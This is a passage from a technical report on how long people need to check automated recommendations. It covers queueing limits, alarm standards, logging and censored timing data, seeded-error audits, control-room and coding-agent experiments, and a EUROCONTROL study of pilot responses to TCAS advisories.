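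A few successful runs are also weak evidence that crews have enough time. In the worked example, where 18% of crews run out of time, three randomly chosen crews would still have about a 55% chance of all finishing in time. Even the result that all 65 crews aligned the valve within 35 minutes is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.5%, at the 95% confidence level, if those crews are a random sample.

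### When the queue sets the limit

So far the deadline has come from the plant, but many reviewers also have a workload deadline. At 80 recommendations an hour, one reviewer has at most 3,600/80 = 45 seconds for each. In general,

workload limit = number of reviewers × share of their time spent reviewing × 3,600 / recommendations per hour

A reviewer who receives 80 recommendations an hour and spends a quarter of that hour on phone calls and other screens has about 34 seconds for each one. The time available is the smaller of the workload limit and the physical limit. If the operator in the worked example also had to keep up with 80 recommendations an hour, they could use little of the 22 minutes before the pump failed unless somebody else took over the queue. Under the NRC report's staffing criteria, nobody should have simultaneous tasks that threaten their ability to act within the analysed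 times.

The 45-second limit is a best case because it assumes that recommendations arrive at regular intervals and the reviewer never pauses. In practice, recommendations tend to arrive in clusters. If 80 an hour arrive at random and each check takes exactly 30 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 30 seconds before the reviewer starts on a recommendation. If each check takes 40 seconds, which is still under 45 seconds, the average wait rises to 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

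That wait uses up part of the physical window. A recommendation with a three-minute deadline would, on average, have only 20 seconds left when the reviewer reached it. Where both kinds of deadline apply, analysts should therefore include the expected wait in the delay they subtract from the physical window, and put urgent cases first in the queue.

### How process plants limit alarms

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with overloaded operators for decades, and their alarm standards cover both the time for each response and how often alarms arrive. The best known are EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard whose international counterpart is IEC 62682.

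ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a signal of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, engineers write down the likely cause, the action the operator should take, what happens if the operator doesn't act, and how long the operator has to act. They set the trigger point early enough to leave that much time, and give the highest priority to alarms with severe consequences and short deadlines. This is the same calculation as in the reactor guidelines, except that here engineers can change when the cue occurs.

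The standard's rough target is an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and the most a person can manage over a long period is two. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. A reviewer with 80 recommendations an hour receives more than 13 every ten minutes. An alarm may take longer to investigate than a recommendation takes to check, so the limits do not apply directly to recommendations. Still, an organisation needs some justification for treating as normal a rate that would count as an alarm flood in a process plant.

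A separate standard, IEC 61511, covers the systems that keep process plants safe, such as automatic shutdowns. Engineers who apply it can count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. For example, if a stuck sensor lets a tank overfill, a high-level alarm triggered by the same sensor will not sound, so the operator's response cannot count. The operator must also have a specific action to take and enough time to take it. Companies often set a minimum of ten minutes or more and rely on automatic equipment when less time is available.

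Even when all these conditions hold, analysts commonly assume that the operator fails one time in ten. The crews in the worked example run out of time more often than that, so their response would not qualify for the usual credit.

### Where a recommendation loses time

When a recommendation takes too long to check, the cause may lie in the recommendation itself. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to find such causes while a system is still being designed. They draw the person's and the software's work as two parallel loops, each with four stages (observe, orient, decide and act). They mark every point where one passes information to the other, list what could go wrong there, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

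Their example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue of arriving aircraft. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023 in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

The analysis focuses on the moment when the controller reads the recommended sequence. If the controller cannot understand it, or takes too long to do so, they still have to choose between that sequence and their own plan, and the software has not saved any time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop reading the recommendations or start accepting them without understanding them.

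Larwood and colleagues give two possible causes of the problem. The traffic may be near the limits of what the designers planned for, which makes the recommendation worse, or the software may be unstable, so that small changes in the data keep altering the sequence.

An unstable recommendation can add a lot to the time needed, because the controller has to start reading again after each change. Suppose a controller needs 25 seconds to understand a sequence, and the software changes it at random intervals averaging 20 seconds. The controller will need about 50 seconds, on average, to get 25 seconds without a change. A test that used a fixed sequence would measure only half of that time. Designers can reduce this delay by making the software keep its current recommendation until another is clearly better, though this could leave an outdated sequence on the screen for longer.

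The study did not time any controllers. A design team using the method would still need simulator trials to measure how many seconds controllers lose to each failure.

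## Measuring the time people actually take

The calculations so far need measured times from real crews, and a demonstration with a few crews provides only a handful. Live work provides many more, because the software that shows a recommendation can also record when someone answers it. But these records are easy to misread, because they may leave out the slowest cases and may include time when nobody was checking the recommendation.

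### Which moments to record

For each recommendation, the system should record five moments:

1. **Shown:** the recommendation appears on the reviewer's screen.
2. **Opened:** the reviewer selects it.
3. **Evidence viewed:** the reviewer opens a reading, image or map that could contradict it.
4. **Decided:** the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects it.
5. **Action effective:** the valve, breaker or vehicle has responded.

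Suppose that at 10:00:00 software recommends opening a breaker. The operator selects the recommendation at 10:00:40, looks at the current on the line at 10:00:48 and accepts at 10:01:05. The breaker opens at 10:01:20. The recommendation was waiting for 40 seconds before the operator selected it, the check took 25 seconds, and the breaker took another 15 to open. If the system logged only the "shown" and "decided" times, the check would appear to have taken 65 seconds. The system should also store the point of no return for each case, so that analysts can see how much of the decision window was left.

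If a study includes wrong recommendations, researchers should also record when the first contrary evidence appeared. In *Shadow operator* (2023), two people in a plant simulator had to take control from an automated operator that made wrong decisions. They never took control sooner than 114 seconds after the wrong decision. But a wrong decision takes a while to affect the plant, so for part of that time they may have had nothing to notice.

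Differences between machines' clocks can distort the measured time. If the server records "opened" and the operator's console records "decided", a console clock that is two seconds ahead makes an eight-second check appear to take ten. The same machine should record both times where possible. Otherwise, technicians should set every machine to a common time source and log any remaining difference. Cameras and eye trackers need a shared signal, such as a flash on the screen, at the start and end of each recording to correct for drift. An error of half a second hardly matters in a 17-minute window, but it is more than 5% of a nine-second one.

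When a review is interrupted, both elapsed time and active time are needed. If a reviewer opens a case, takes a 60-second phone call and approves the case 15 seconds later, the elapsed time is 75 seconds and the active time is at most 15. Elapsed time shows whether the decision came soon enough, and active time limits how much checking the reviewer could have done.

Batch approvals need their own label. If someone selects 20 recommendations and approves them all with one click after 40 seconds, a simple log may show 40 seconds of review for each, when the average was two seconds. Analysts should record this as one decision covering 20 cases, because they cannot know how the reviewer divided the time.

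### Keeping the cases that time out

Suppose reviewers have up to 60 seconds for each of 100 recommendations. They decide 48 within 40 seconds and another 22 before the limit, and the other 30 time out. An analyst who deletes the timeouts will calculate that reviewers decided 69% of cases (48 of 70) within 40 seconds, when the true share is 48% (48 of 100).

Statisticians call the 30 unfinished cases censored. The analyst knows that each would have taken more than 60 seconds, but not how much more. Deleting them removes the slowest cases, and entering 60 seconds for each treats them as finished. The right entry for each is "60 seconds, undecided". The analyst can then still find the median, the time of the 50th decision. But no calculation can recover the time within which reviewers finish 95% of cases, because they finished only 70% within the limit. Measuring that time would require a simulator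 trial with a longer limit.

Sometimes cases end early at different times, for example because the software withdraws a recommendation. The standard tool is then the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

share still undecided = product, over each decision time, of (1 − decisions made then / cases still open just before)

Suppose ten cases are open. A reviewer decides one at 12 seconds, which leaves 90% undecided. The software withdraws another at 15 seconds, so eight remain. When the reviewer decides one of those at 20 seconds, the estimated share still undecided falls to 0.9 × 7/8, or about 79%. Counting the withdrawn case as a decision would give 70%.

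The method assumes that the withdrawn cases would have taken about as long as the others still open. This assumption fails if the software withdraws recommendations when a situation gets worse, since those may be the hardest cases to judge.

Even a correct analysis of censored cases measures only how long people take under the current time limit. People hurry when they know a deadline is coming, as the luggage screeners did, so the result can be shorter than the time a proper check requires.

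### What each instrument can show

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Every click, in every case, at low cost | Whether anyone read the screen |
| Screen recording and eye tracking | What was on the screen and where the person looked | Whether they understood it |
| Radar and vehicle recordings | When the aircraft or vehicle responded | When the person noticed and decided |
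| Simulator trials | Responses to errors too dangerous to create in live work | The distractions and boredom of an ordinary shift |
| Interviews | Why someone skipped a check | Accurate durations, and lapses they never noticed |

Radar and vehicle recordings capture real emergencies, and EUROCONTROL uses radar data to study how pilots respond to collision warnings. The recorded response time includes both the person's delay and the machine's, so analysts have to estimate the machine's delay and subtract it.

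Simulator trials can also leave out colleagues. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment in a replica grid control room with 16 operator consoles. Because of Covid restrictions, the researchers studied one participant at a time instead of a full team. Times from such a trial exclude the minutes operators might spend consulting each other, and the trial doesn't show which errors a colleague would have caught.

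### Why time on screen is not review

The logged time that a recommendation stays open can be a misleading measure of how carefully someone checked it. A reviewer can leave a recommendation open for two minutes while reading something else, whereas an expert who knows which value to look at may check the same one properly in four seconds.

Approval rates also don't show how carefully people check recommendations. The RisCanvi tool predicts the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and staff can confirm or change its assessment. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time. That figure could reflect careless approval or many easy cases that the tool gets right. To distinguish the two, an auditor needs to know which assessments were wrong.

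An auditor can test reviewers with seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations made to resemble real ones and placed at random among the correct ones. The software records whether the reviewer catches each error and how long they take, and it blocks the action if they accept a wrong recommendation. The auditor also has to count how many correct recommendations the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

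Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, or 75%. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The auditor then splits the cases at the median time taken, 20 seconds:

| Time taken | Seeded errors | Caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds | 30 | 20 | 67% | 49% to 81% |
| 20 seconds or more | 30 | 25 | 83% | 66% to 93% |

Reviewers caught 17 percentage points more errors in the slower cases, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from −5 to +37 points. Extra time may therefore have a large benefit or none.

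For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the auditor needs about 105 seeded errors in each group. A difference between 70% and 80% would require about 290 in each. If one recommendation in 100 is a seeded error, the 210 errors needed in the first case require 21,000 recommendations, or more than 260 hours of work for a reviewer who handles 80 an hour. These figures also hold only if the cases are independent. If a few careful people supply most of the slow cases, the auditor may be measuring differences between people instead of the effect of time.

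With more data, the auditor can plot the share of errors caught in each of several bands of review time. The share may fall as review time rises, because reviewers tend to spend longest on the hardest cases and miss more of them. This would not mean that extra time makes people worse at catching errors.

### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, combined seeded errors with detailed timing. They asked 36 people, most with intermediate Python skills, to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In each of two rounds of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one that passed them despite a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants moved on when they were satisfied,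 so the study shows how people use time when the window is not short.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the seeded defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable cases (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they left the defect in place. They were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% of the time on the others. Their typing speed did not differ. They may have spent the pauses reading and thinking, but the logs are not enough to confirm this.

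The 10.8 minutes cover the whole task, including the time participants spent correcting the program after they had spotted the defect. Some of the extra five minutes therefore resulted from finding the defect, so the difference does not show how much longer a successful check takes. Recording when each participant spotted the defect would separate checking time from correction time.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) in which they left a silent defect unfixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. But these ratings helped mainly when the researchers compared each one with the same person's usual rating. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not necessarily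 check more than others.

A simple activity log would also have been misleading. Participants did some checking beyond the required automatic test in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk relevant to the task in only 40 and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they failed to recognise what the evidence meant.

Eye tracking did not reliably distinguish successes from failures. Across all participants, people moved their gaze between fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other moved their gaze between more points per minute when they fixed the defect. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish successes from failures either.

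A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), the second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds more widely, auditors who tell reviewers immediately that they missed a seeded error will inflate the catch rate on the next case. They could avoid this by waiting until the end of the shift to give feedback.

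### Separating speed from the best possible accuracy

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants chose how long to spend, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of time. An experimenter can do this by assigning time limits at random and measuring accuracy at each limit. The resulting curve is called a time-accuracy function. The invented curve from the earlier discussion of short checks has the usual shape:

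c(t) = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−(t − 3)/10))

Here 0.8 is the ceiling, 3 is the initial delay in seconds, and 10 sets the pace of the rise. Two displays can give the same result at one time limit for different reasons. Suppose display A follows the curve above, while display B has a ceiling of 0.5 and replaces the 10 with 4.3:

| Seconds allowed | Errors caught with display A | Errors caught with display B |
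|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 75% | 50% |

A test with a ten-second limit would show no difference between displays A and B, but extending the window to 30 seconds would nearly double the catch rate with display A and add only ten points with display B. People using display B need better evidence or training more than they need time.

The curve has three unknowns, so fitting it requires at least three time limits, and in practice more are needed. Some limits should be short enough that people catch almost nothing, and some long enough that accuracy has levelled off. The luggage experiments used two limits each, which is enough to show that time matters but not to determine the level at which accuracy stops improving.

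Researchers often plot sensitivity instead of the share of errors caught, so that people do not seem to improve simply by rejecting more. One common measure is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good recommendations rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 20% of good recommendations scores about 1.7. If the same reviewer still catches 80% under a shorter limit but rejects 60% of good recommendations, the score falls to about 0.6.

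### The Torino control-room experiments

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Politecnico di Torino and partner institutions tested an AI support system in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, formed four equal groups. The first had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, and the third also had procedures on screen. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus an AI system that recommended actions and exact settings.

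Each participant faced three faults. The first two affected the pressure in a methanol tank. The third set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 participants with and without the AI system. The AI group reacted, finished their adjustments and recovered the plant faster. They also kept closer to the prescribed settings, but the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. Questionnaires indicated that the AI group had a lower workload and less awareness of the situation. During the alarm flood, the AI group's accuracy fell and its reported workload rose.

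These results cannot show whether faster operators would have caught a wrong recommendation, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal and judged the participants against them. The shorter times may mean only that people can follow good advice quickly.

Eye tracking also showed that some people in the AI group concentrated on the AI's advice, some read only the ordinary procedures, and others used both. The group's average time therefore combines the times of people who used the recommendation and people who barely looked at it.

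In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) measured reaction time from the start of the fault until the participant switched a control from automatic to manual, and recovery time from the start of the fault until the alarm cleared. Both include the delay before the participant had anything to respond to, so neither measures the time taken to review a recommendation.

"Response time" meant something different for each fault. For the first, it ended with the last adjustment to a valve, and for the second, with the switch to a backup supply. Participants who never switched were recorded as "error" instead of being given a time, so an average of the recorded times would leave them out. For the third fault, response time was how long a participant kept the temperature under control, so longer was better. The test ended at 1,080 seconds, and the times of people who reached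 the end were censored.

During the alarm flood, the group with sorted alarms had longer response times and fewer errors than the group with unsorted alarms. *Managing the unexpected* treats the longer times as a drawback, although by the study's own definition they are a success. The researchers also filled in six missing accuracy values with zeros, which would count as perfect settings because they measured accuracy as a squared error. They have published the records, described in *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), so others could repeat the analysis and treat these cases differently.

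The team also reported problems with collecting the data in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The AI system had a button for acknowledging its suggestions, but participants often forgot to press it, and several did not notice a suggestion at first. A missing click could therefore mean someone ignored the advice, never saw it, or followed it without pressing the button. Some participants turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow the full procedure. Comparing cases with and without AI use would therefore partly compare people who were short of time with people who were not.

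### What distorts the measurement

People who know they are being tested check more carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first round, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51% in the second. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement. An organisation can tell staff that it uses seeded errors without saying when, and run the test for months so that the novelty wears off.

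Answering questions during a task also takes time. The Torino researchers asked participants about the situation at three points in each scenario without pausing the simulator, and some found the questions intrusive when they were short of time or facing many alarms. A study that does this should log the questions as interruptions.

A minimum-time rule can make the log useless as evidence that people checked. If software disables the "accept" button for 20 seconds, recorded times will bunch just above 20 seconds, whether people check or wait. If the median time rises from 8 to 21 seconds after the rule starts but reviewers still catch 60% of seeded errors, they are probably spending most of the added time waiting.

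Seeding errors in a live system can do harm even if the wrong action is blocked, because a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a false case may miss the deadline for a real one. Auditors can hold back seeded errors when the queue is busy, but then they measure detection only in quiet periods, when it is probably at its best. Dangerous errors and very short windows are better tested in a simulator. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, for example, clinicians reviewed simulated patients with sepsis, and some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately unsafe, such as sharply increasing a drug that raises blood pressure in a patient whose pressure was already high.

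Detailed timing is also surveillance of staff. If managers use it to rank or discipline people, reviewers have a reason to open evidence they do not read, and the log will then record checks that never happened. The Torino team concluded that operators accept eye tracking only in tests and simulators. An organisation can limit the intrusion by publishing results for teams and deleting raw recordings early. Analysts still need to compare each person's fast and slow cases, which they can do without naming anyone if each person has a coded identifier and someone outside the line of management holds the key.

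## Aircraft collision warnings and air traffic control

When TCAS tells a pilot to climb, the aircraft also reports the advisory to radar stations on the ground. Researchers can therefore see roughly when each instruction appeared on ordinary flights, and how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending a few seconds later. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did this for EUROCONTROL in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They used 12 months of recordings, covering more than nine million flight hours, from the crowded airspace over western and central Europe.

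Pilots are not meant to check whether an advisory is right, so these recordings show how people act on a recommendation, not how they review it. The failures are late, weak or missing responses, which are the opposite of trusting automation too much.

### What an advisory asks for

A "climb" or "descend" advisory calls for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. A "level off" advisory tells a pilot to stop climbing or descending, and 65% of the advisories in the study were of this type. Nearly all the rest told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds. Michalski and Drozdowski could not score these advisories because the radar messages did not include the speeds to avoid.

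TCAS assumes that the pilot responds five seconds after an advisory and then accelerates at 0.25g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. An aircraft in level flight should therefore reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute just over eight seconds after the advisory. If a later advisory reverses or strengthens the first, the *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* assumes an acceleration of 0.35g.

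A weak response can reduce separation as much as a late one. In the earlier example of two airliners 25 seconds apart, a pilot who starts on time gains about 460 feet by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, but only about 240 feet at 750 feet per minute, which is less than the 350 feet TCAS is designed to achieve. A pilot who started the full climb almost nine seconds late would also gain about 240 feet.

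### Scoring one climb advisory

Michalski and Drozdowski analysed the 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since a shorter one may end before the pilot can respond. They compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed eight seconds after the advisory began, and again at 12 and 16 seconds if the advisory was still in force. They compared speeds only at these points, so the study gives no distribution of reaction times.

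They used two scoring methods. Method A follows industry guidance strictly and asks only whether the aircraft has reached the required speed. Method B, which they added after experts commented on the first results, also considers what the aircraft was doing when the advisory appeared. It calculates the speed that a pilot could have reached after a five-second delay and allows 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data. For a climb advisory, the target at eight seconds is

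target = the smaller of (starting speed + 3 × 482.6 − 300) and 1,200

where all speeds are in feet per minute, descents are negative, and the 3 is the number of seconds left for accelerating.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when its pilot hears "Climb, climb". A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes will be climbing at about 448 feet per minute at the eight-second check. Subtracting the allowance gives a target of 148. The two methods would score different pilots as follows:

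| Vertical speed after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing at 1,300 | Followed | Following |
| Climbing at 448 | Too weak | Following |
| Climbing at 100 | Too weak | Weak response |
| Descending at 500 | Opposite | Weak response |
| Descending at 1,000 | Opposite | No response |
| Descending at 1,500 | Opposite | Opposite |

The pilot in the second row did everything the designers expect and still failed under Method A. Four seconds later, a pilot has had seven seconds to accelerate and the target is 1,200 under both methods, so this excuse no longer applies. Both methods label a climb "excessive" if it is faster than the advisory calls for.

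Method B can also overstate compliance, because an aircraft already climbing at 1,300 feet per minute counts as following a climb advisory even if the pilot does nothing.

### What the pilots did

The share of advisories that pilots followed depended heavily on the type:

| Advisory | A, 8 s | A, 12 s | A, 16 s | B, 8 s | B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 21% | 14% | 30% | 21% |
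| Descend | 25% | 31% | 23% | 34% | 31% |
| Level off from a descent | 42% | 68% | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| Level off from a climb | 44% | 58% | 58% | 62% | 57% |
| All scored | 38% | 55% | 58% | 55% | 54% |

The study's best-known figure, the 38% in the bottom row, covers 1,032 scored advisories. Method B gives 55% at the same moment for only 894 advisories, but a fuller breakdown of 1,029 advisories in the same report also gives 55%. Much of the apparent disobedience at eight seconds therefore comes from a method that ignores the starting speed.

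That explanation does not rescue the figures for climb and descend advisories. At 12 seconds, the two methods count exactly the same number of pilots as following, 19 of 91 for climbs and 27 of 88 for descents. Together that is 26%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 33%. Adding the ten pilots who responded too strongly, and so at least got out of the way, brings it to 31%. No figure for either type is higher than 34%. (Michalski and Drozdowski give the maximum as 33%, but their own table shows 41 of 122 pilots following descend advisories at eight seconds.)

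The rise from 38% to 55% under Method A looks like pilots correcting their initial responses, and many did so for level-off advisories. Under Method B, 78 of the 177 pilots who were levelling off too weakly at eight seconds were following the advisory fully by 12 seconds.

Most pilots told to climb or descend were responding at 12 seconds much as they had been at eight. Of the 66 whose response was weak at eight seconds and whose advisory was still in force at 12, only six had improved enough to count as following it. Another 41 had not responded at all at eight seconds, and only one of them had begun to move in the right direction four seconds later. A delay of a second or two beyond the assumed schedule therefore does not explain most of these weak or absent responses.

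The later checks are hard to compare with the first because they leave out advisories that had already ended. More than a third of the 148 climb advisories had ended by 12 seconds, and only 42 lasted to 16 seconds. An advisory may end early because the pilot responded well, so those still in force may include a higher share of poor responses. At 16 seconds, 56 of the 81 pilots who still had a climb or descend advisory had not reached the required speed. In the opening example, the point of no return came about nine seconds after the advisory.

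Aircraft in level flight had the worst results, although their pilots did not have to stop or reverse an existing climb or descent. Of 38 that received a climb or descend advisory, two were following it at eight seconds and 24 showed no response. The sample is small, but pilots' behaviour differed greatly from the five-second model in the case where the model should fit best.

### "Opposite" responses that were mostly late

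Method A classed 34% of responses at eight seconds as opposite, which would mean that a third of pilots were making the situation worse. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the study's first edition, described opposite responses to level-off advisories as pilots increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, then repeated the 34% figure in a reminder to pilots and controllers.

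Method B later produced very different results. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the advisory. By this measure, one pilot out of 759 responded to a level-off advisory in the opposite direction, and the share across all advisory types was about 1%.

Most of the others were probably late. Aircraft that received level-off advisories were often climbing or descending fast, averaging more than 2,100 feet per minute in the cases Michalski and Drozdowski examined. A pilot climbing at that rate who responds exactly as TCAS assumes will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, which a strict method can misclassify as disobedience. In one case they show, Method A scored the response as opposite, although the aircraft did level off more than 20 seconds after the advisory and passed the other with 952 feet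 between them.

A late response can still be dangerous, but it needs a different remedy from a response in the wrong direction. An airline that believes a third of its pilots fly the wrong way will train them to recognise the direction of the advisory, which will not help much if the pilots understand the advisory but wait to follow it.

### How accurate the radar is

The ground system updates its picture every four seconds, and the messages that report an advisory carry no time stamp. According to Drozdowski and Michalski, the eight-second check may therefore fall as late as 11 seconds after the advisory. This error gives pilots up to three extra seconds to respond before the check.

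Another error that counts against them comes from tracking software, which smooths the recorded heights to give controllers a steady display. The measured vertical speed can therefore lag behind the real one. Method B's allowance of 300 feet per minute covers some of this lag. Data from the aircraft's flight recorders would settle most of these questions, but airlines seldom share it, for legal and commercial reasons among others.

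Comparisons between groups are limited by the small number of advisories in some of them. Under Method B, crews of Embraer regional jets followed 72% of advisories and crews of Cessna business jets followed 30%, but the Cessna figure is based on only 57 advisories. The warning that pilots mishandled more than half of the strengthened and reversed advisories is based on even fewer advisories. The study's table of second advisories lists 29 that called for a climb or descent. Only six of those were explicit reversals or orders to climb or descend faster, and pilots followed three of them.

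### Whether poor responses brought aircraft closer

Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the height difference at closest approach. They limited this part to aircraft that received a single advisory and passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. After they excluded excessive responses, 38 climb and descend advisories remained.

Under Method B's scoring, the seven pilots who followed the advisory passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of about 460 feet. The 26 who did not respond averaged about 280 feet. One of them passed within 24 feet of the other aircraft's height, although the two aircraft could have been most of a mile apart horizontally.

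The difference is in the expected direction, but its size is uncertain. Nobody calculated how far apart the aircraft would have been without an advisory. The 1,000-foot limit also excludes pilots who responded and gained more height than that, which may be one reason non-responders make up about two-thirds of this group but less than a quarter of all pilots told to climb or descend.

The height difference at closest approach is a poor measure of the response to a level-off advisory, because the closest approach can come long afterwards, when both aircraft are flying at their assigned heights.

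Some crews had no decision window because their TCAS could not give them an advisory. In a separate 14-day sample of airline flights, 696 of 122,068 reported a mode in which TCAS announces nearby traffic but never gives an advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong setting. A further check found 1,715 flights with TCAS switched off, broken or not installed.

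### Why pilots hold back

The radar study did not examine why pilots don't follow advisories. The best evidence on this comes from a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association. Pilots reported not following 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft (45% of cases). SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* notes that the survey was voluntary and that earlier estimates of the share not followed ranged from 1% to 35%.

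Pilots who answer a voluntary survey about past mistakes may differ from those who don't, and they may forget or excuse some of them. The survey's 15% is also lower than the radar figures partly because the two measure different things. A pilot who climbed gently would probably report following the advisory, but that climb would count as a weak response under Method B. Under that method, about 10% of pilots had not responded or had moved the wrong way at eight seconds, which is closer to the survey figure.

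Michalski and Drozdowski did not find that pilots complied better at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot. They concluded that their data contradicted the belief that pilots fail to follow advisories mainly because they can see the other aircraft. Under Method A, only 4 of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet counted as followed.

However, their figures are partly consistent with the explanation. Below 10,000 feet, 18 of 61 aircraft told to climb were still descending at the eight-second check, compared with 8 of 87 above that height. Some pilots at low altitude may have kept descending because they could see the other aircraft, while a different cause may explain why pilots at high altitude respond too gently. This is only a possible reading, because aircraft at low altitude may also have been descending more often when the advisory came.

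Responses also differed by type of flight. After eight seconds, 13 of 101 airline crews had not responded to a climb advisory, compared with 22 of 47 crews on business, cargo, military and other flights. The most common fault among airline crews was a weak response, which occurred in 47 of the 101 cases.

Level-off advisories give pilots another reason to wait. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute (50 feet per second), and a controller has told its pilot to stop 1,000 feet below another aircraft. If TCAS issues a level-off advisory 35 seconds before the two would reach the same height, the climbing aircraft is still 1,750 feet below the other and 750 feet below its assigned height. The pilot already plans to level off about 15 seconds later, so the advisory can seem pointless. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay responding until they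 reach the assigned height.

TCAS does not take into account the altitude at which the pilot plans to level off, so it would give the same advisory if the pilot had misheard the controller or set the wrong altitude in the autopilot. The pilot will usually be right that there was no danger, but a pilot who gets used to waiting in harmless cases has little time left to recognise a dangerous one.

Pilots also get little practice. The recordings contain about one initial advisory for every 7,200 flight hours. A pilot flying 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years, so almost all practice has to be in a simulator. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covers advisories to pass through the other aircraft's height only about 30% of the time. Only around 5% of pilots involved in events where an advisory was not followed reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so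 a complete lack of training probably explains few of the failures. EUROCONTROL recommends realistic simulator sessions without advance warning, which would test whether pilots respond when they are not expecting an advisory. An autopilot function such as the one Airbus offers can also help crews fly the required speed.

### What a controller can do

Controllers do not have time to act as a second check on an advisory. Even where a control centre displays the message from the aircraft, up to four of the crew's nine seconds may have passed before it arrives. That could leave five seconds for the controller to notice the message, find something wrong with it and speak to the pilot, and for the pilot to change course. European rules also require the pilot to follow the advisory even if the controller objects.

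An aircraft that moves too far in response to a warning disrupts the controller's plan and can create a conflict with a third aircraft, which the controller then has to deal with. Pilots often kept climbing or descending for too long. When TCAS calculated that they had gained enough separation and instructed them to level off, 63 of 138 had still not slowed their climb or descent enough after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that these pilots were reluctant to give up separation they had just gained. An aircraft that keeps climbing at 1,500 feet per minute for an extra 20 seconds rises 500 feet, half the usual distance to the next aircraft above.

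Before an advisory appears, the aircraft are still far apart and controllers have more time. Software that helps them find conflicts at this stage brings back the risk that they will follow bad advice, as in the air traffic task that Strickland, Boag and colleagues studied.

Slower climbs would also prevent some advisories. If the aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute slowed to 1,500 as it approached its assigned height, a 35-second threshold would be 875 feet below the other aircraft. The climbing aircraft would level off 1,000 feet below, so it would not trigger the advisory. Pilots would receive fewer advisories that they consider unnecessary, though climbs would take slightly longer.

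## Cars, trains and ships: taking over from automation

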